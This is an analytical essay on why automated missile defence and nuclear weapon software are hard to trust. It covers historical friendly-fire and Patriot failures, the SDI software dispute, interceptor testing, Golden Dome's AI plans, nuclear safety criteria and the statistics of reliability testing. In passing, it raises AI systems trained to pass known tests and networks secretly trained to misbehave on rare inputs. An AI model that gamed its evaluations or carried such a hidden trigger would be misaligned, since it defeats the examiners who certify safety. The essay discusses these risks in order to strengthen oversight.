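In the worst of these accidents, a human commander rather than an automatic system decided to fire. On 3 July 1988 the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes*, which was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 with two missiles and killed all 290 people on board. The Airbus had taken off from Bandar Abbas seven minutes earlier on a scheduled flight to Dubai. Captain Will Rogers gave the order because he believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter coming to attack him.

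The ship's recorded data showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian identification code. Crew members told the captain it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed. One had also reported a military code, probably because he had left his equipment pointing at Bandar Abbas, an airport that airliners shared with the Iranian air force, and picked up a reply from a military aircraft on the ground. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the Navy's investigation, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed. He blamed stress and the crew's tendency to fit new information to the attack they were expecting.

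That verdict somewhat understates the machine's role. The large displays in front of the captain did not show the aircraft's altitude. To tell whether it was climbing, someone had to read a number from a small screen, remember it and compare it with a later reading, all during a gun battle. Fogarty himself recommended changes to the displays.

Supporters of automation can fairly cite this case. A program that compared two altitude readings would always have determined correctly whether the aircraft was climbing, and a rule against firing on climbing aircraft might have saved 290 lives. But Aegis could not tell an Airbus from an F-14 by radar alone. A more automated ship would still have depended on the identification code, and the crew had assigned the aircraft the wrong one.

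### Dhahran: an error nobody could see

On the evening of 25 February 1991, the same day as the *Jarrett* incident, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery was covering the area but did not fire. In a 1992 report, GAO traced the failure to the way the battery's computer kept time.

Patriot's clock counted tenths of a second. To convert the count into seconds, the software multiplied it by one tenth, which has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals. The computer cut the number off after 24 bits, which made it too small by about 0.000000095. The battery had been running for more than 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, so the error had grown to

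3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds.

After first detecting a missile, Patriot used the missile's speed and the time to predict where it would appear next, and searched only a small window around that point. GAO calculated that a timing error of 0.34 seconds moved the window by 687 metres. The radar found nothing there, so the software treated the first detection as spurious and dropped it. GAO estimated that the window would already have missed a Scud after the system had been running for about 20 hours.

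A clock error need not matter if the software only compares two times that are wrong by the same amount, because the errors cancel. The numerical analyst Robert Skeel pointed out in 1992 that programmers had recently added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software but not to others. After that change the errors no longer cancelled, and the old flaw became dangerous.

This was plainly a machine error, but people had two chances to catch it. Israeli users had told the Americans on 11 February that Patriot lost accuracy after eight hours of continuous use. On 21 February the Army's Patriot office warned other users against "very long" running times, without saying how long was too long. Restarting the system would have reset the clock. The corrected software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

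Patriot's designers had expected it to move around Europe and run for a few hours at a time, and it had passed its tests under those conditions. No operator at Dhahran could have overruled the mistake, because the screen showed no missile and no sign of a fault.

### Patriot's friendly fire in 2003

On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the classification rules were based on the characteristics of such missiles from around the world, when they should have been much narrower and based on what Iraq had. The Tornado's electronic identification had probably also failed without the crew knowing.

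Human error also played a large part. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming at them, and fired. Their communications were incomplete, so they could not easily consult a headquarters with a wider view. The next day, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot fired at the radar and hit it, causing no casualties.

On 2 April another Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the officer in charge did not mean to fire yet. She ordered the launchers made ready without realising that the battery was in automatic mode, and they fired at once. The operators had the authority to stop the system but did not know it was about to fire.

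In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a group of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reported on Patriot's performance. Patriot batteries had engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and probably destroyed them all. But the board criticised the system's largely automatic operation, in which operators were trained to trust the software. That method suited the kind of heavy missile attack NATO had once expected. In Iraq there were few missiles, and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past some sixty Patriot units.

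The board reckoned that this gave Patriot millions of opportunities to mistake a friendly aircraft for a threat, so even a very small error rate could kill people. If there were two million opportunities, two fatal mistakes would be a rate of one in a million, which few tests could detect. The Iraqi air force did not fly during the invasion, so every aircraft that a Patriot battery classified as a threat was friendly. A warning that would have been plausible over Cold War Germany was therefore nearly always wrong over Kuwait, just as an alarm is more likely to be false in peacetime than in a crisis.

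### Red Sea and Kuwait

People still make similar mistakes with newer equipment. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* shot down an American F/A-18 that was returning to the carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. The ship also fired at a second F/A-18 and narrowly missed. Its crew had been defending against Houthi drones and missiles that night and mistook the jets for anti-ship missiles.

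The Navy published its investigation in December 2025. The investigators judged that the captain was wrong to order the shot on the information available to him, and that he poorly understood what was happening around the ship. They also criticised the watch team for not challenging him, and found that the *Gettysburg* had trained too little with the rest of the carrier group. The systems that identify friendly aircraft and share tracks between ships were not working properly, which contributed to the captain's poor understanding of the situation.

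In the 2026 war against Iran, US Central Command announced that Kuwaiti air defences had mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters on 2 March, during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six crew members ejected and survived. Press reports later attributed the shots to a Kuwaiti fighter pilot, not a missile battery. If the reports are right, the incident was a pilot's error and is not evidence against automatic fire.

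Human crews therefore do not set a very high standard, since they made the deadliest mistake and probably the two most recent ones. This is an argument for better automation in missile defence, but the Patriot cases weaken it, because the software misclassified two aircraft and failed to track a missile it had already detected.

### The dispute over software for Reagan's missile shield

Years of use have given people the chance to find and correct such faults in all these weapons, but a shield against a large nuclear attack would not have that advantage. Computer scientists argued about this in the 1980s, after President Reagan proposed the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a partly space-based defence against Soviet missiles. Its software would have had to track thousands of objects, pick out the warheads and assign weapons to them within minutes.

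David Parnas, a leading software engineer who had long worked with the US Navy, joined a panel advising the programme on computing. He resigned in June 1985 and set out his reasons in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*. He argued that even if someone wrote the software, nobody could ever have good reason to trust it.

He starts from the premise that testing reveals less about software than about most other engineered products. An engineer who tests a bridge under several loads can assume that it will behave much the same under the loads in between, because small changes in load have small effects. In software, a single wrong bit can change a program's behaviour completely, so success in one case proves little about a slightly different one. A large program also has far too many possible states to test them all.

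People do rely on large programs, but Parnas thought that they do so only after long use under real conditions, while users report faults and programmers fix them. SDI could not go through that process, for several reasons:

- Nobody could stage a realistic test, with thousands of missiles and decoys and nuclear explosions in space.
- The designers could not know in advance what Soviet warheads and decoys would look like to the sensors.
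- The network would be losing satellites and weapons during the battle, in patterns that nobody could predict.
- The fighting would be over in perhaps half an hour, which left no time to find an error and correct it.

Parnas had little hope that artificial intelligence would help. The expert systems of the time encoded rules of thumb that programmers got by watching and questioning specialists. He considered such programs harder to predict than conventional ones, and therefore harder to trust. Machine learning has replaced those methods, but it has not solved his problem of how to justify confidence in behaviour that nobody has been able to observe.

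The rest of his panel, the Eastport Study Group, disagreed with him in a report of December 1985. They accepted that a centralised system, in which one vast program coordinated every sensor and weapon, would be extremely hard to build and test. They criticised the Pentagon's contractors for designing the hardware before the software. They proposed dividing the defence into many groups of satellites that would fight largely on their own and exchange little information. Engineers could then test a small group thoroughly and infer from it how the whole would perform. Two groups might waste interceptors by firing at the same warhead, but the panel thought simpler software justified the waste.

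The inference works only if the groups are independent. Parnas replied that they could not be, since they would have to share data to tell warheads from decoys. They would probably also run the same software, and so have the same faults. A failure in the telephone network, which supporters of SDI often cited as a large, distributed and reliable system, later illustrated his point. On 15 January 1990 one of AT&T's long-distance switches restarted, and its messages to neighbouring switches triggered an error in software that all of them were running. They restarted too, and triggered the same error in other switches. About half of the calls on the network failed for nine hours.

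In 1988, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment noted in *SDI: Technology, Survivability, and Software* that the telephone system had become dependable only after extensive use and modification. The office saw a significant probability that a missile defence would fail catastrophically the first, and presumably only, time it was used in a real war. It added that there would always be doubts about the software's dependability and about any estimate of it.

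Parnas and the Office of Technology Assessment had the stronger argument about defence against a full Soviet attack. Their reasoning is a much weaker objection to a defence against a handful of missiles, because a test can fairly closely simulate an attack of that size.

### How well has the United States tested its homeland interceptors?

The United States eventually built a defence of this smaller kind. Ground-based Midcourse Defense, described in CSIS's *Ground-based Midcourse Defense (GMD) System*, had 44 interceptors in Alaska and California as of 2021. Each carries a kill vehicle into space, where the vehicle uses its own sensors to steer into the warhead. That last stage is automatic, but the launch is not. The director of the Missile Defense Agency, quoted in the U.S. Army's *100th Missile Defense Brigade integral to MDA flight test*, said that the brigade's soldiers "pull the trigger".

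The Missile Defense Agency counted 12 successful intercepts in 19 attempts between 1999 and late 2021. Another success in December 2023, against an intermediate-range missile, brought the total to 13 in 20, or 65%. The failures had various causes. The table in *Ground-Based Intercept (GBI) Intercept Tests* (Lewis and Grego, 2021), compiled for a physicists' study of missile defence, shows that the cooling of the kill vehicle's sensor failed in one early test and that the vehicle did not separate from its rocket in the next.

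The recent record is better, with four successes in a row since 2014, but four tests in almost ten years are not many. Only two of them used a target with the range of an intercontinental missile. The first of those two was in 2017, thirteen years after the agency declared the system ready for limited defence.

Operators can compensate for a mediocre interceptor by firing several. If each had a 65% chance and succeeded or failed independently of the others, four of them would stop a warhead with a probability of

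1 − 0.35⁴ ≈ 98.5%.

In 2019 the Missile Defense Agency fired two interceptors at one target for the first time, and Wasserbly reported a hit in *US Ground-based Midcourse Defense missiles score first salvo intercept, MDA says*. But the calculation for four interceptors relies on the same assumption the Eastport panel made, that failures are independent. A decoy that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool all four, since they work in the same way, so the real chance of an intercept could be much closer to 65%.

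The value of even the 65% figure depends on how realistic the tests were. In the first successful intercept, in 1999, data from the test range guided the interceptor close to the target before the kill vehicle began guiding itself. In Lewis and Grego's table, the first seven interceptors all launched between 2:22 and 4:39 p.m., and the decoys were a few balloons. John Tierney, a former congressman who heads the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, called the tests highly scripted because the crews knew the timing in advance and the weather and daylight suited the interceptor.

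The agency rejects this, at least for its later tests. Defense Daily's *Missile Defense Head Explains Test Success, Relation To Realistic Threat* reported that the agency's director in 2017, Vice Admiral Jim Syring, called that year's intercept realistic and said it replicated a threat the agency was worried about. Some scripting is also unavoidable, since range safety alone requires people to know roughly when and where a target will fly.

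The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is an independent testing office, so its view carries more weight than that of the Missile Defense Agency or the agency's critics. *Missile Defense System (MDS)*, its report for the 2025 fiscal year, credits the homeland system with a demonstrated ability to stop a small number of missiles that use simple countermeasures. It also finds that the agency often designs flight tests to demonstrate a new capability rather than to be operationally realistic. Tests and simulations have included too little variety in decoys, jamming, debris and the size of attacks.

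No homeland interceptor attempted a live intercept in that fiscal year. The agency showed that its new radar in Alaska could track a target resembling an intercontinental missile, and it simulated the intercept. Simulation could in principle fill many of the gaps between flights, but DOT&E says nobody can fully assess the system without an end-to-end digital model. The agency withdrew funding for that model in 2024. Nobody has rigorously tested the whole system against cyberattack in realistic conditions either.

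Testing delays have made the shortage of evidence worse. Hong, Girardi and colleagues at the Institute for Defense Analyses cite a 2020 GAO finding that, over a decade, the Missile Defense Agency carried out only 37% of its annual testing as planned. The current interceptor's successor will not have a flight test until 2029.

Shorter-range defences have a stronger record and have also been used in combat. By late 2021, the agency had counted 92 hits in 112 attempts for all its systems that destroy a target by colliding with it. Collins, the agency's current director, told Congress in April 2026 that American, Israeli and partner forces had defeated Iranian raids of more than 100 ballistic missiles in April 2024 and more than 200 that October. Parnas thought software needed this kind of real use, and the agency has used the data to improve its programs.

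THAAD helped defend Israel against Iranian and Houthi missiles in the 2025 fiscal year, but DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, still wants its revised software to go through proper operational testing. DOT&E also has no access to the Army's data on how Patriot has performed in Ukraine, so it cannot fully check the most extensive combat record of any of these systems.

### Golden Dome's tests and its plans for AI

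The Trump administration now wants a shield closer in ambition to Reagan's. Golden Dome, which the President ordered in January 2025, would combine existing defences with new satellites, sensors and interceptors, some of them in orbit, to protect the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles. The Pentagon has not published the design. The programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, has promised an operational capability by the summer of 2028.

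The programme has reported two major tests. The first was in autumn 2025, and Defense Daily's *Without Reconciliation, ‘There Is No Golden Dome Because There Is No Funding’* (2026) quotes Guetlein as saying only that it scored a bullseye and showed that the approach to command and control was right. The second, against drones and cruise missiles, was in June 2026 at White Sands Missile Range in New Mexico. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced afterwards that a system called Dynamic Defense Autonomous Defeat had "flawlessly and autonomously cued, targeted, and eliminated a multitude of incoming threats". The weapons included directed energy, a category that covers lasers and high-power microwaves.

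Guetlein called it the most complex integrated missile defence test the country had carried out. The Missile Defense Agency and its partners had organised it in under six months, which is fast by the standards of the homeland interceptor programme. Guetlein's deputy, Lieutenant General Brian Gibson, said in DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) that both tests were meant to validate software and new links between sensors and weapons.

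The White Sands test is useful evidence that such links can work. It followed a live demonstration of the command network by the nine companies building it, after which Guetlein judged the network "comparable" to existing ones, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Industry Consortium Conducts Live C2 Demonstration for Golden Dome*. But the targets Hegseth described did not include a ballistic missile, let alone a warhead in space among decoys, so the test did not cover the hardest part of the problem. He did not say how many targets there were or what "autonomously" meant. The word could mean anything from an operator approving each shot to nobody being involved, and it could describe a system that follows written rules or one that uses machine learning.

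Guetlein described the test as a fraction of what the programme must deliver by 2028. According to NDTV Profit's *What Is Golden Dome?* (2026), the Pentagon reportedly plans for no more than a demonstration under ideal conditions by the end of 2028.

There has been less independent scrutiny than for the older interceptors. *The Challenge of Funding Golden Dome* (Albon, 2026) reports that DOT&E did not oversee the June test. A separate body leads the validation and coordinates with DOT&E, whose role Hegseth has moved to limit. So far, the only public evidence that every threat was defeated is the statement of the people running the programme.

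Guetlein regards AI as essential to the system, mainly for handling data. His office has set up a platform called ApexR, which, according to Aerospace America (2026), gathers sensor data and uses AI to interpret it. He said at an August 2026 symposium that Golden Dome must combine military, commercial and allied sensors, choose the best weapon for each threat, fire it and assess the damage, and that all of this requires AI. He did not say which of these steps would use machine learning and which conventional software.

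He also wants operators to be able to set the amount of automation, "from none to fully automated", according to Defense Daily's *Golden Dome’s Space-Based Interceptor Competition Passes First Test; Homeland System Needs AI* (2026). They would move towards full automation as the fighting became too fast for people. Dan Wald of Booz Allen Hamilton, a contractor now competing to build Golden Dome's orbital interceptors, made a similar argument in 2025, telling Defense One that people should move from "in the loop" to "on the loop" when firing at missiles.

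An adjustable automation setting is sensible in principle, and Aegis and Patriot have long had one. But operators would choose the most automation in the largest and most confusing attacks, conditions that nobody has been able to test. They would also have to recognise, under pressure, when the setting no longer suited the situation. In 2003 the Patriot crews were using a method designed for mass missile attacks while the sky was full of friendly aircraft, and the officer whose battery shot down Lieutenant White did not know which mode it was in.

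Golden Dome's structure raises the Eastport panel's question again. Guetlein wants Patriot, THAAD, Aegis and the rest to work as one system. That should waste fewer interceptors and give each crew a better picture of what is in the air, which might have helped the crew of the *Gettysburg*. But it would also give up some of the independence that was supposed to make SDI testable in parts. Gibson, however, calls the architecture "disaggregated", with existing systems continuing under their own programmes. Testers can learn a good deal from testing a Patriot battery alone if it can still fight with its own radar and software when the shared network is wrong. But if the battery relies on the network's combined data to identify its targets, they will also have to test the network, at something like the scale of the attack it is meant to stop.

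## The safety standards that nuclear weapons and their software must meet

Since 1968, the United States has set numerical limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear explosion. Engineers cannot crash enough bombers to measure how often the bombs on board would explode, so they have developed other ways to argue that a weapon meets the limits. Their methods are a useful guide to what it would take to trust a learned system near a nuclear weapon.

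### How improbable an accidental explosion must be

In the 1950s, officials based safety standards for nuclear weapons on the risk they thought the public would accept. *Acceptable Premature Probabilities for Nuclear Weapons*, a 1957 report from Sandia, an American weapons laboratory, built on a 1955 Army study. According to an analysis published by the Federation of American Scientists, Sandia's criterion was that accidental nuclear explosions should be expected to kill no more Americans a year than natural disasters such as hurricanes, floods and earthquakes. This is the expected-loss rule, L/C, with L as the annual death toll from natural disasters.

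Such reasoning sometimes produced very loose limits. Weaver's *One in a Million, Given the Accident* describes an early Pentagon study that also used natural disasters as its benchmark. It recommended limiting the yearly probability of an explosion to one in 100,000 for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 for atomic bombs. The limit for atomic bombs would allow about a 21% chance of at least one explosion in 30 years.

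By the late 1960s, agencies were calculating the risk in incompatible ways. Some assumed an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of one. It was often unclear whether a figure applied to one weapon or all of them, or to a year or a lifetime. Bombers carrying hydrogen bombs had crashed near Palomares in Spain in 1966 and near Thule in Greenland in January 1968, scattering radioactive material both times.

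On 14 March 1968 Carl Walske, who chaired the Pentagon's Military Liaison Committee, sent the Atomic Energy Commission a letter that settled the units. Wolfgang (2012), in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme*, reproduces the limits, now known as the Walske criteria. The probability that faulty components cause a premature nuclear detonation must not exceed:

- one in a billion per warhead over its lifetime, in normal storage and operation;
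- one in a million per warhead for each accident or exposure to abnormal conditions, such as a fire or a lightning strike.

Both limits apply until the weapon receives its prearm signal, which is the first step in using it and can still be reversed. A nuclear detonation here means a yield greater than four pounds of TNT. Walske also required weapons to be "one-point safe", meaning that if the conventional explosive goes off at a single point, as it might in a crash, the chance of a nuclear detonation must be no more than one in a million.

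All three limits are still in force. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026), an order approved in August, repeats them for new and refurbished weapons. The accident limit is stricter than it may look, because designers must assume that an accident has happened and get no credit for careful flying that makes one less likely. The lifetime limit applies to each warhead, so the total risk grows with the stockpile. If each of 5,000 warheads just met that limit, the chance that any of them would explode during its lifetime would be about one in 200,000.

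### How designers support these numbers

Testing alone cannot show that a weapon meets the criteria. Wolfgang estimates that verifying a failure probability of one in a million would require testing tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than anyone would make for the weapons. The record of real accidents is also too short to give a meaningful accident rate, and the next accident may be unlike any before it.

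Ordinary electrical faults could defeat early safety devices. Many bombs had a switch that a small motor turned from "safe" to "ready" when it received 28 volts from the aircraft. In a crash, a loose wire could supply the same voltage. In the late 1960s, Sandia's engineers began burning circuit boards and found that the boards could melt and short-circuit, and that wires from opposite sides of a warhead could touch. They put the remains in a "burned board room" to show to managers and Pentagon officials.

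The design approach that followed rests on three principles. The first is isolation, which means enclosing the detonators and firing circuits in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. The barrier has openings so that the weapon can still work when the President orders its use, and a switch called a strong link guards each opening.

Incompatibility means that the switch, a strong link, opens only for a long, specific pattern of signals that a short circuit, lightning or mains power is extremely unlikely to produce. The weapon does not store the pattern, and a wrong pattern locks the switch permanently.

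No barrier survives every fire, so designers add inoperability. The weapon cannot explode without a part called a weak link, which they make from material that fails at a fairly low temperature. Wolfgang compares the weak link to an ice cream bar and the strong link to a steel padlock. Engineers can tell which will melt first without predicting how hot a fire will get.

They can then multiply probabilities. Two strong links that each fail in one accident in a thousand would fail together in one in a million, and testers can check a rate of one in a thousand much more easily than one in a million. But, as with several interceptors fired at one warhead, this works only if the failures are independent. If a tenth of the first link's failures had a cause that also defeated the second, both would fail in about one accident in 10,000, a hundred times the limit. Weaver acknowledges that true independence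 is harder to achieve in more complex designs.

Engineers can use a metal's melting point to predict how a weak link will behave in a fire nobody has tested, but they have no obvious equivalent for predicting how a large neural network will respond to an image nobody has tried. A neural network is a learned system that computes its output from millions or billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Adding a second network would not help much if both had learned from the same missile data, because they would probably share some of their mistakes.

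The United States was slow to apply its own standard. In 1990, more than two decades after Walske's letter, only half the weapons in the stockpile had the new safety design. The Pentagon and the laboratories had been reluctant to pay for refitting old weapons. A strict nuclear standard is therefore not good evidence that everything in service meets it.

### The surety standards and their numerical limits

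The Walske criteria concern the warhead. The aircraft, missiles and launch equipment around it come under the Pentagon's four nuclear surety standards, where surety means safety, security and control. They require "positive measures", meaning deliberate design features or procedures, to:

1. prevent weapons that are in accidents, or that a crew jettisons, from producing a nuclear yield;
2. prevent anyone from deliberately prearming, arming, launching or releasing a weapon without orders from a competent authority;
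3. prevent any of those steps from happening inadvertently, in normal conditions or credible abnormal ones;
4. keep the weapons adequately secure.

Manual 91-118, as amended by the Department of the Air Force (2023), turns these standards into design requirements for bombers and land-based missiles. The table gives the manual's limits on the probability of each unwanted event. The limits for events before a nuclear yield apply in normal conditions.

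| Unwanted event | Maximum probability |
|---|---|
| The system sends the prearm signal by mistake | One in a million per aircraft or missile, over the system's lifetime |
| The system sends other power or messages to the warhead by mistake | One in 10,000 per aircraft or missile, over the system's lifetime |
| A missile's motor ignites by accident | One in 10 million per missile, over the system's lifetime |
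| A ground-based missile goes through its programmed launch by mistake | One in a trillion per missile, over the system's lifetime |
| An aircraft drops a weapon while the release system is locked | One in a million per weapon station, over the system's lifetime |
| An aircraft drops a weapon by mistake while the release system is unlocked | One in 1,000 each time the crew unlocks it |
| The arming system fails after prearming but before launch or release | One in 10,000 per prearmed weapon |
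| The system wrongly confirms that a weapon's navigation is sound | One in 1,000 per missile |
| A nuclear yield without any of the signals or flight conditions that enable one | One in a billion per weapon, over the stockpile's lifetime |
| A nuclear yield in an accident, without those enabling signals or conditions | One in a million per weapon exposed |
| A nuclear yield after prearming and deliberate launch or release, but without the arming signal | One in 10,000 per event |

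The limits become looser as people take more deliberate steps towards using the weapon. A mistaken launch has the strictest limit, presumably because nobody can recall the missile. A limit of one in a trillion per missile comes to one in 2.5 billion over the life of a 400-missile force. Nobody could observe a rate that low, so designers have to calculate it, for example by multiplying the failure rates of four independent barriers that each fail once in a thousand times.

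Some of the rules are qualitative. No single component failure, and no two independent human errors or unauthorised acts, may prearm or launch a weapon. Designers must also ensure that no single operator can send the authorisation and launch commands. Before September 2023 the text read "authorization or launch command". The new wording could mean that one person may send either command but not both, and the memorandum that changed it contains no explanation.

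Another rule is that a ground-based missile may launch only if someone intentionally operates the authorisation and launch controls. No other system may authorise a launch or start the sequence. An AI program that could start a launch by itself would break this rule, however reliable it was.

Civil aviation has similar requirements. American and European regulators want any failure that would stop an airliner from flying and landing safely to have an average probability of no more than about one in a billion per flight hour. They also reject any design in which a single failure could cause such a catastrophe. Walske's limit of one in a billion covers a warhead's whole lifetime. Spread over 30 years, or about 263,000 hours, it is some 260,000 times stricter per hour. This comparison exaggerates the difference, since the aviation limit counts only hours in flight and a warhead is idle for most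 of its life.

Aviation regulators do not set a failure rate for software, partly because a rate that low is very hard to test. They sort programs by how much harm a failure would do, and require stricter development and checking for the more dangerous ones. The Air Force treats nuclear software in much the same way.

### The rules for nuclear software

The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (manual 91-119, 2020) covers software that handles "critical signals", which authorise, prearm, arm, launch or release a weapon, or make it safe again. Its definition of software includes configuration files, parameters and data files that affect what the weapon system does. It would therefore include a neural network's weights, even if a developer called them data.

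Every critical signal must begin with a deliberate act by an authorised person. The software may issue the final, irreversible signal only after two separate human confirmations, and the design must prevent anyone from giving either one by accident. A single action must be enough to cancel the process at any time before launch or release. Designers should also avoid putting a human merely "on the loop", as in the manual's example of a system that prearms a weapon automatically unless the operator flips a switch.

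The coding rules are meant to make the software predictable. It must not be able to modify its own instructions or those of another program. It must use the same memory layout every time it runs, and it may not claim more memory once it is running. Developers must write new software in Ada, C or C++, and they may not leave in unused code or use global variables, which any part of a program can alter.

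Software that initiates or can alter a critical signal also needs an independent examination, called a Nuclear Safety Cross-Check Analysis. The examiners must belong to a different company or government organisation from the developers, who may not hire them onto the same programme for at least three years. The examiners look for sabotage as well as mistakes, and finish by rebuilding the program and comparing it bit for bit with the delivered version. They keep their test methods secret from the developers. This secrecy would suit machine learning well, because developers who know the test can train a system to pass it.

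### Which rules could a neural network meet?

The table takes the most favourable case, a fairly small network that engineers have finished training and then frozen.

| Rule | Could a frozen network meet it? |
|---|---|
| The software cannot modify its own instructions | Yes, but a network that went on learning in service could not |
| Developers use Ada, C or C++ | Yes, if they convert the finished network to one of these |
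| The memory layout is fixed, and the program claims no more memory once running | Yes, if the network has a fixed size |
| Software that cancels signals or makes a weapon safe does not run in a random or unpredictable order | Yes |
| There is no unused code and there are no global or uninitialised variables | Yes, in the code that runs the network |
| Examiners can understand the source code and audit it easily | Yes for that code, but not for the weights |
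| Developers can trace each safety requirement to the smallest unit of software | No, since no particular weight corresponds to a requirement |
| The system performs authorised functions "and nothing else" | Nobody knows how to show this for a large network |
| Two human confirmations precede launch or release | The rule applies whatever the software is, and a network cannot supply the confirmations |
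| The training data are adequate, and the software copes with unfamiliar or adversarial input | There is no such rule |

Passing the coding rules would prove very little about a neural network. The Air Force prefers to check for unused code with a test that runs every statement at least once. In a conventional program, different inputs trigger different statements, so this test exercises much of what the program can do. A neural network's code may consist of a few lines of multiplication and addition that all run on every input. The network could therefore pass the test with a single image, which would reveal almost nothing about how it treats other images.

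The audit rule is the most serious obstacle. Examiners must have enough information to determine "conclusively" whether the software complies, and a list of a million weights does not give them that, although a developer might argue that the rule does not cover weights because it refers to source code. Examiners would also struggle to find sabotage, since someone could train a network to misbehave on a rare input without leaving any trace in the code. The U.S. Senate's *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* (2026), a bill introduced in June, would require only that AI in weapon systems be auditable and explainable "to the greatest extent possible".

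Examiners would not need an explanation if they could test every input. The Air Force accepts this for one small component, a program that translates memory addresses, provided developers test every possible combination of addresses. A network whose only inputs are a few switch positions might also qualify. But an infrared image just 16 pixels square, with 256 levels of brightness, has more than 10^600 possible versions, too many to test.

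Language models would have even more trouble meeting these standards. They normally run on general-purpose computers, which the manual bars from any component that can affect a critical signal. Developers may use commercial or open-source software only after fully reviewing its source code. Chatbots also usually choose their words partly at random, though engineers can turn off this randomness.

These rules are not an absolute ban. A programme that cannot comply with a rule may apply for a deviation, and the Air Force could rewrite the rule, as it began to do in 2025. Segura's *DAF Weapons Safety Division rewrites nuclear safety design criteria* reports that more than 80 specialists from the Air Force, other agencies and industry met for three days to work on the rewrite. One aim was to keep up with "emerging technology", though the announcement does not mention machine learning. The new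 criteria were expected to be published later in 2025, according to the Air Force Safety Center's *DAF Weapons Safety Division Re-writes Nuclear Safety Design Criteria* (2025), the caption to a photograph taken on 4 June that year.

In mid-July 2026, however, the Air Force's publications site still carried the March 2020 edition, with amendments from August 2022. Machine learning does not appear in any of the edition's ten chapters. The network's difficulties come from rules written for conventional programs, and the Air Force has not published a decision on whether learned software could ever qualify.

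### What falls outside the rules

These rules are strict about software that operates between a person's decision and the weapon, but much less strict about software that influences the decision. Aircraft mission-planning software, for example, does not need nuclear safety certification, because the Department of the Air Force reasons that the operator establishes human intent by entering the targeting data into the weapon system. An AI program could apparently choose the route and the target without certification, as long as a person typed in the result.

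These rules also seem not to cover warning software. A program that classifies infrared flashes or advises a president does not send a signal to arm or launch anything. The rules probably would not have covered the faulty chip of June 1980 either, since it was in equipment that sent reports to command posts. Other requirements, some of them classified, may well govern warning and communications systems. But the one-in-a-trillion limit on a mistaken launch covers faults in the weapon system, not the chance that a president orders a launch because of a false alarm. The nuclear manuals do not cover non-nuclear interceptors at all.

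The Federation of American Scientists' analysis applies Sandia's 1957 criterion to full-scale nuclear war and arrives at a maximum acceptable probability of 0.0005% a year, or one war in 200,000 years. It estimates that the actual risk is at least a hundred times higher. The risk estimate is rough and the criterion is debatable, as the analysis notes. This limit would have to cover every path to nuclear war, so the limit for errors in warning software alone would be even lower.

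Weaver suggests applying some lessons from weapon design to command and control, by adding more features that fail safe and so produce fewer false positives. This could work for the equipment that carries launch orders, because a weapon that receives no order stays where it is. The Air Force's software manual relies on the same idea, treating software's failure to pass on a launch command as a reliability problem and generally not a safety problem.

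An early-warning system has no safe state to default to, because silence and an alarm can both be dangerous. Its designers therefore cannot copy the weak link, a component that makes a bomb safe by disabling it. They need evidence that the software gives the right answer in time.

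## How many tests it takes to show that failure is rare

The most direct evidence that failure is rare would be a long series of tests in which the software made no mistakes, though even a perfect record proves less than one might expect.

Suppose a program fails each test with probability p, and the tests are independent, so that the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a perfect record would be a surprising piece of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at 5%, so the largest failure rate that still fits a perfect record is the one for which

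(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is very close to −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost equal to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

If a program passes all n tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A program with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean tests needed | Time at one test a day | Time at one test a second |
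|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 300 | 10 months | 5 minutes |
| One in 1,000 | 3,000 | 8 years | 50 minutes |
| One in a million | 3 million | 8,200 years | 35 days |
| One in a billion | 3 billion | 8.2 million years | 95 years |

If the program fails once during testing, ruling out a failure rate of one in 1,000 takes about 4,700 tests instead of 3,000. If engineers then fix the fault, they have a new program and, strictly speaking, should start counting again. This is a particular problem with machine learning, because retraining a network can change its behaviour on inputs it used to handle correctly.

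Live missile tests are far too few for this method. The American homeland interceptors have made only 20 attempts to hit a target. Had all 20 succeeded, the failure rate could still have been as high as 14%. Their four successes in a row since 2014 are consistent with a failure rate of up to 53%. (The approximation is too rough for so few tests, so these figures come from the exact formula.)

### Why nobody can test for one failure in a billion hours

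For a failure rate per hour, n is the number of hours the system runs. Civil aviation's limit is one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Showing that a system meets it would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years, without such a failure.

Two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, looked for a way around this limit and found none (*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, 1993). They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, which would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 114 years, but test budgets at the time rarely covered more than ten copies.

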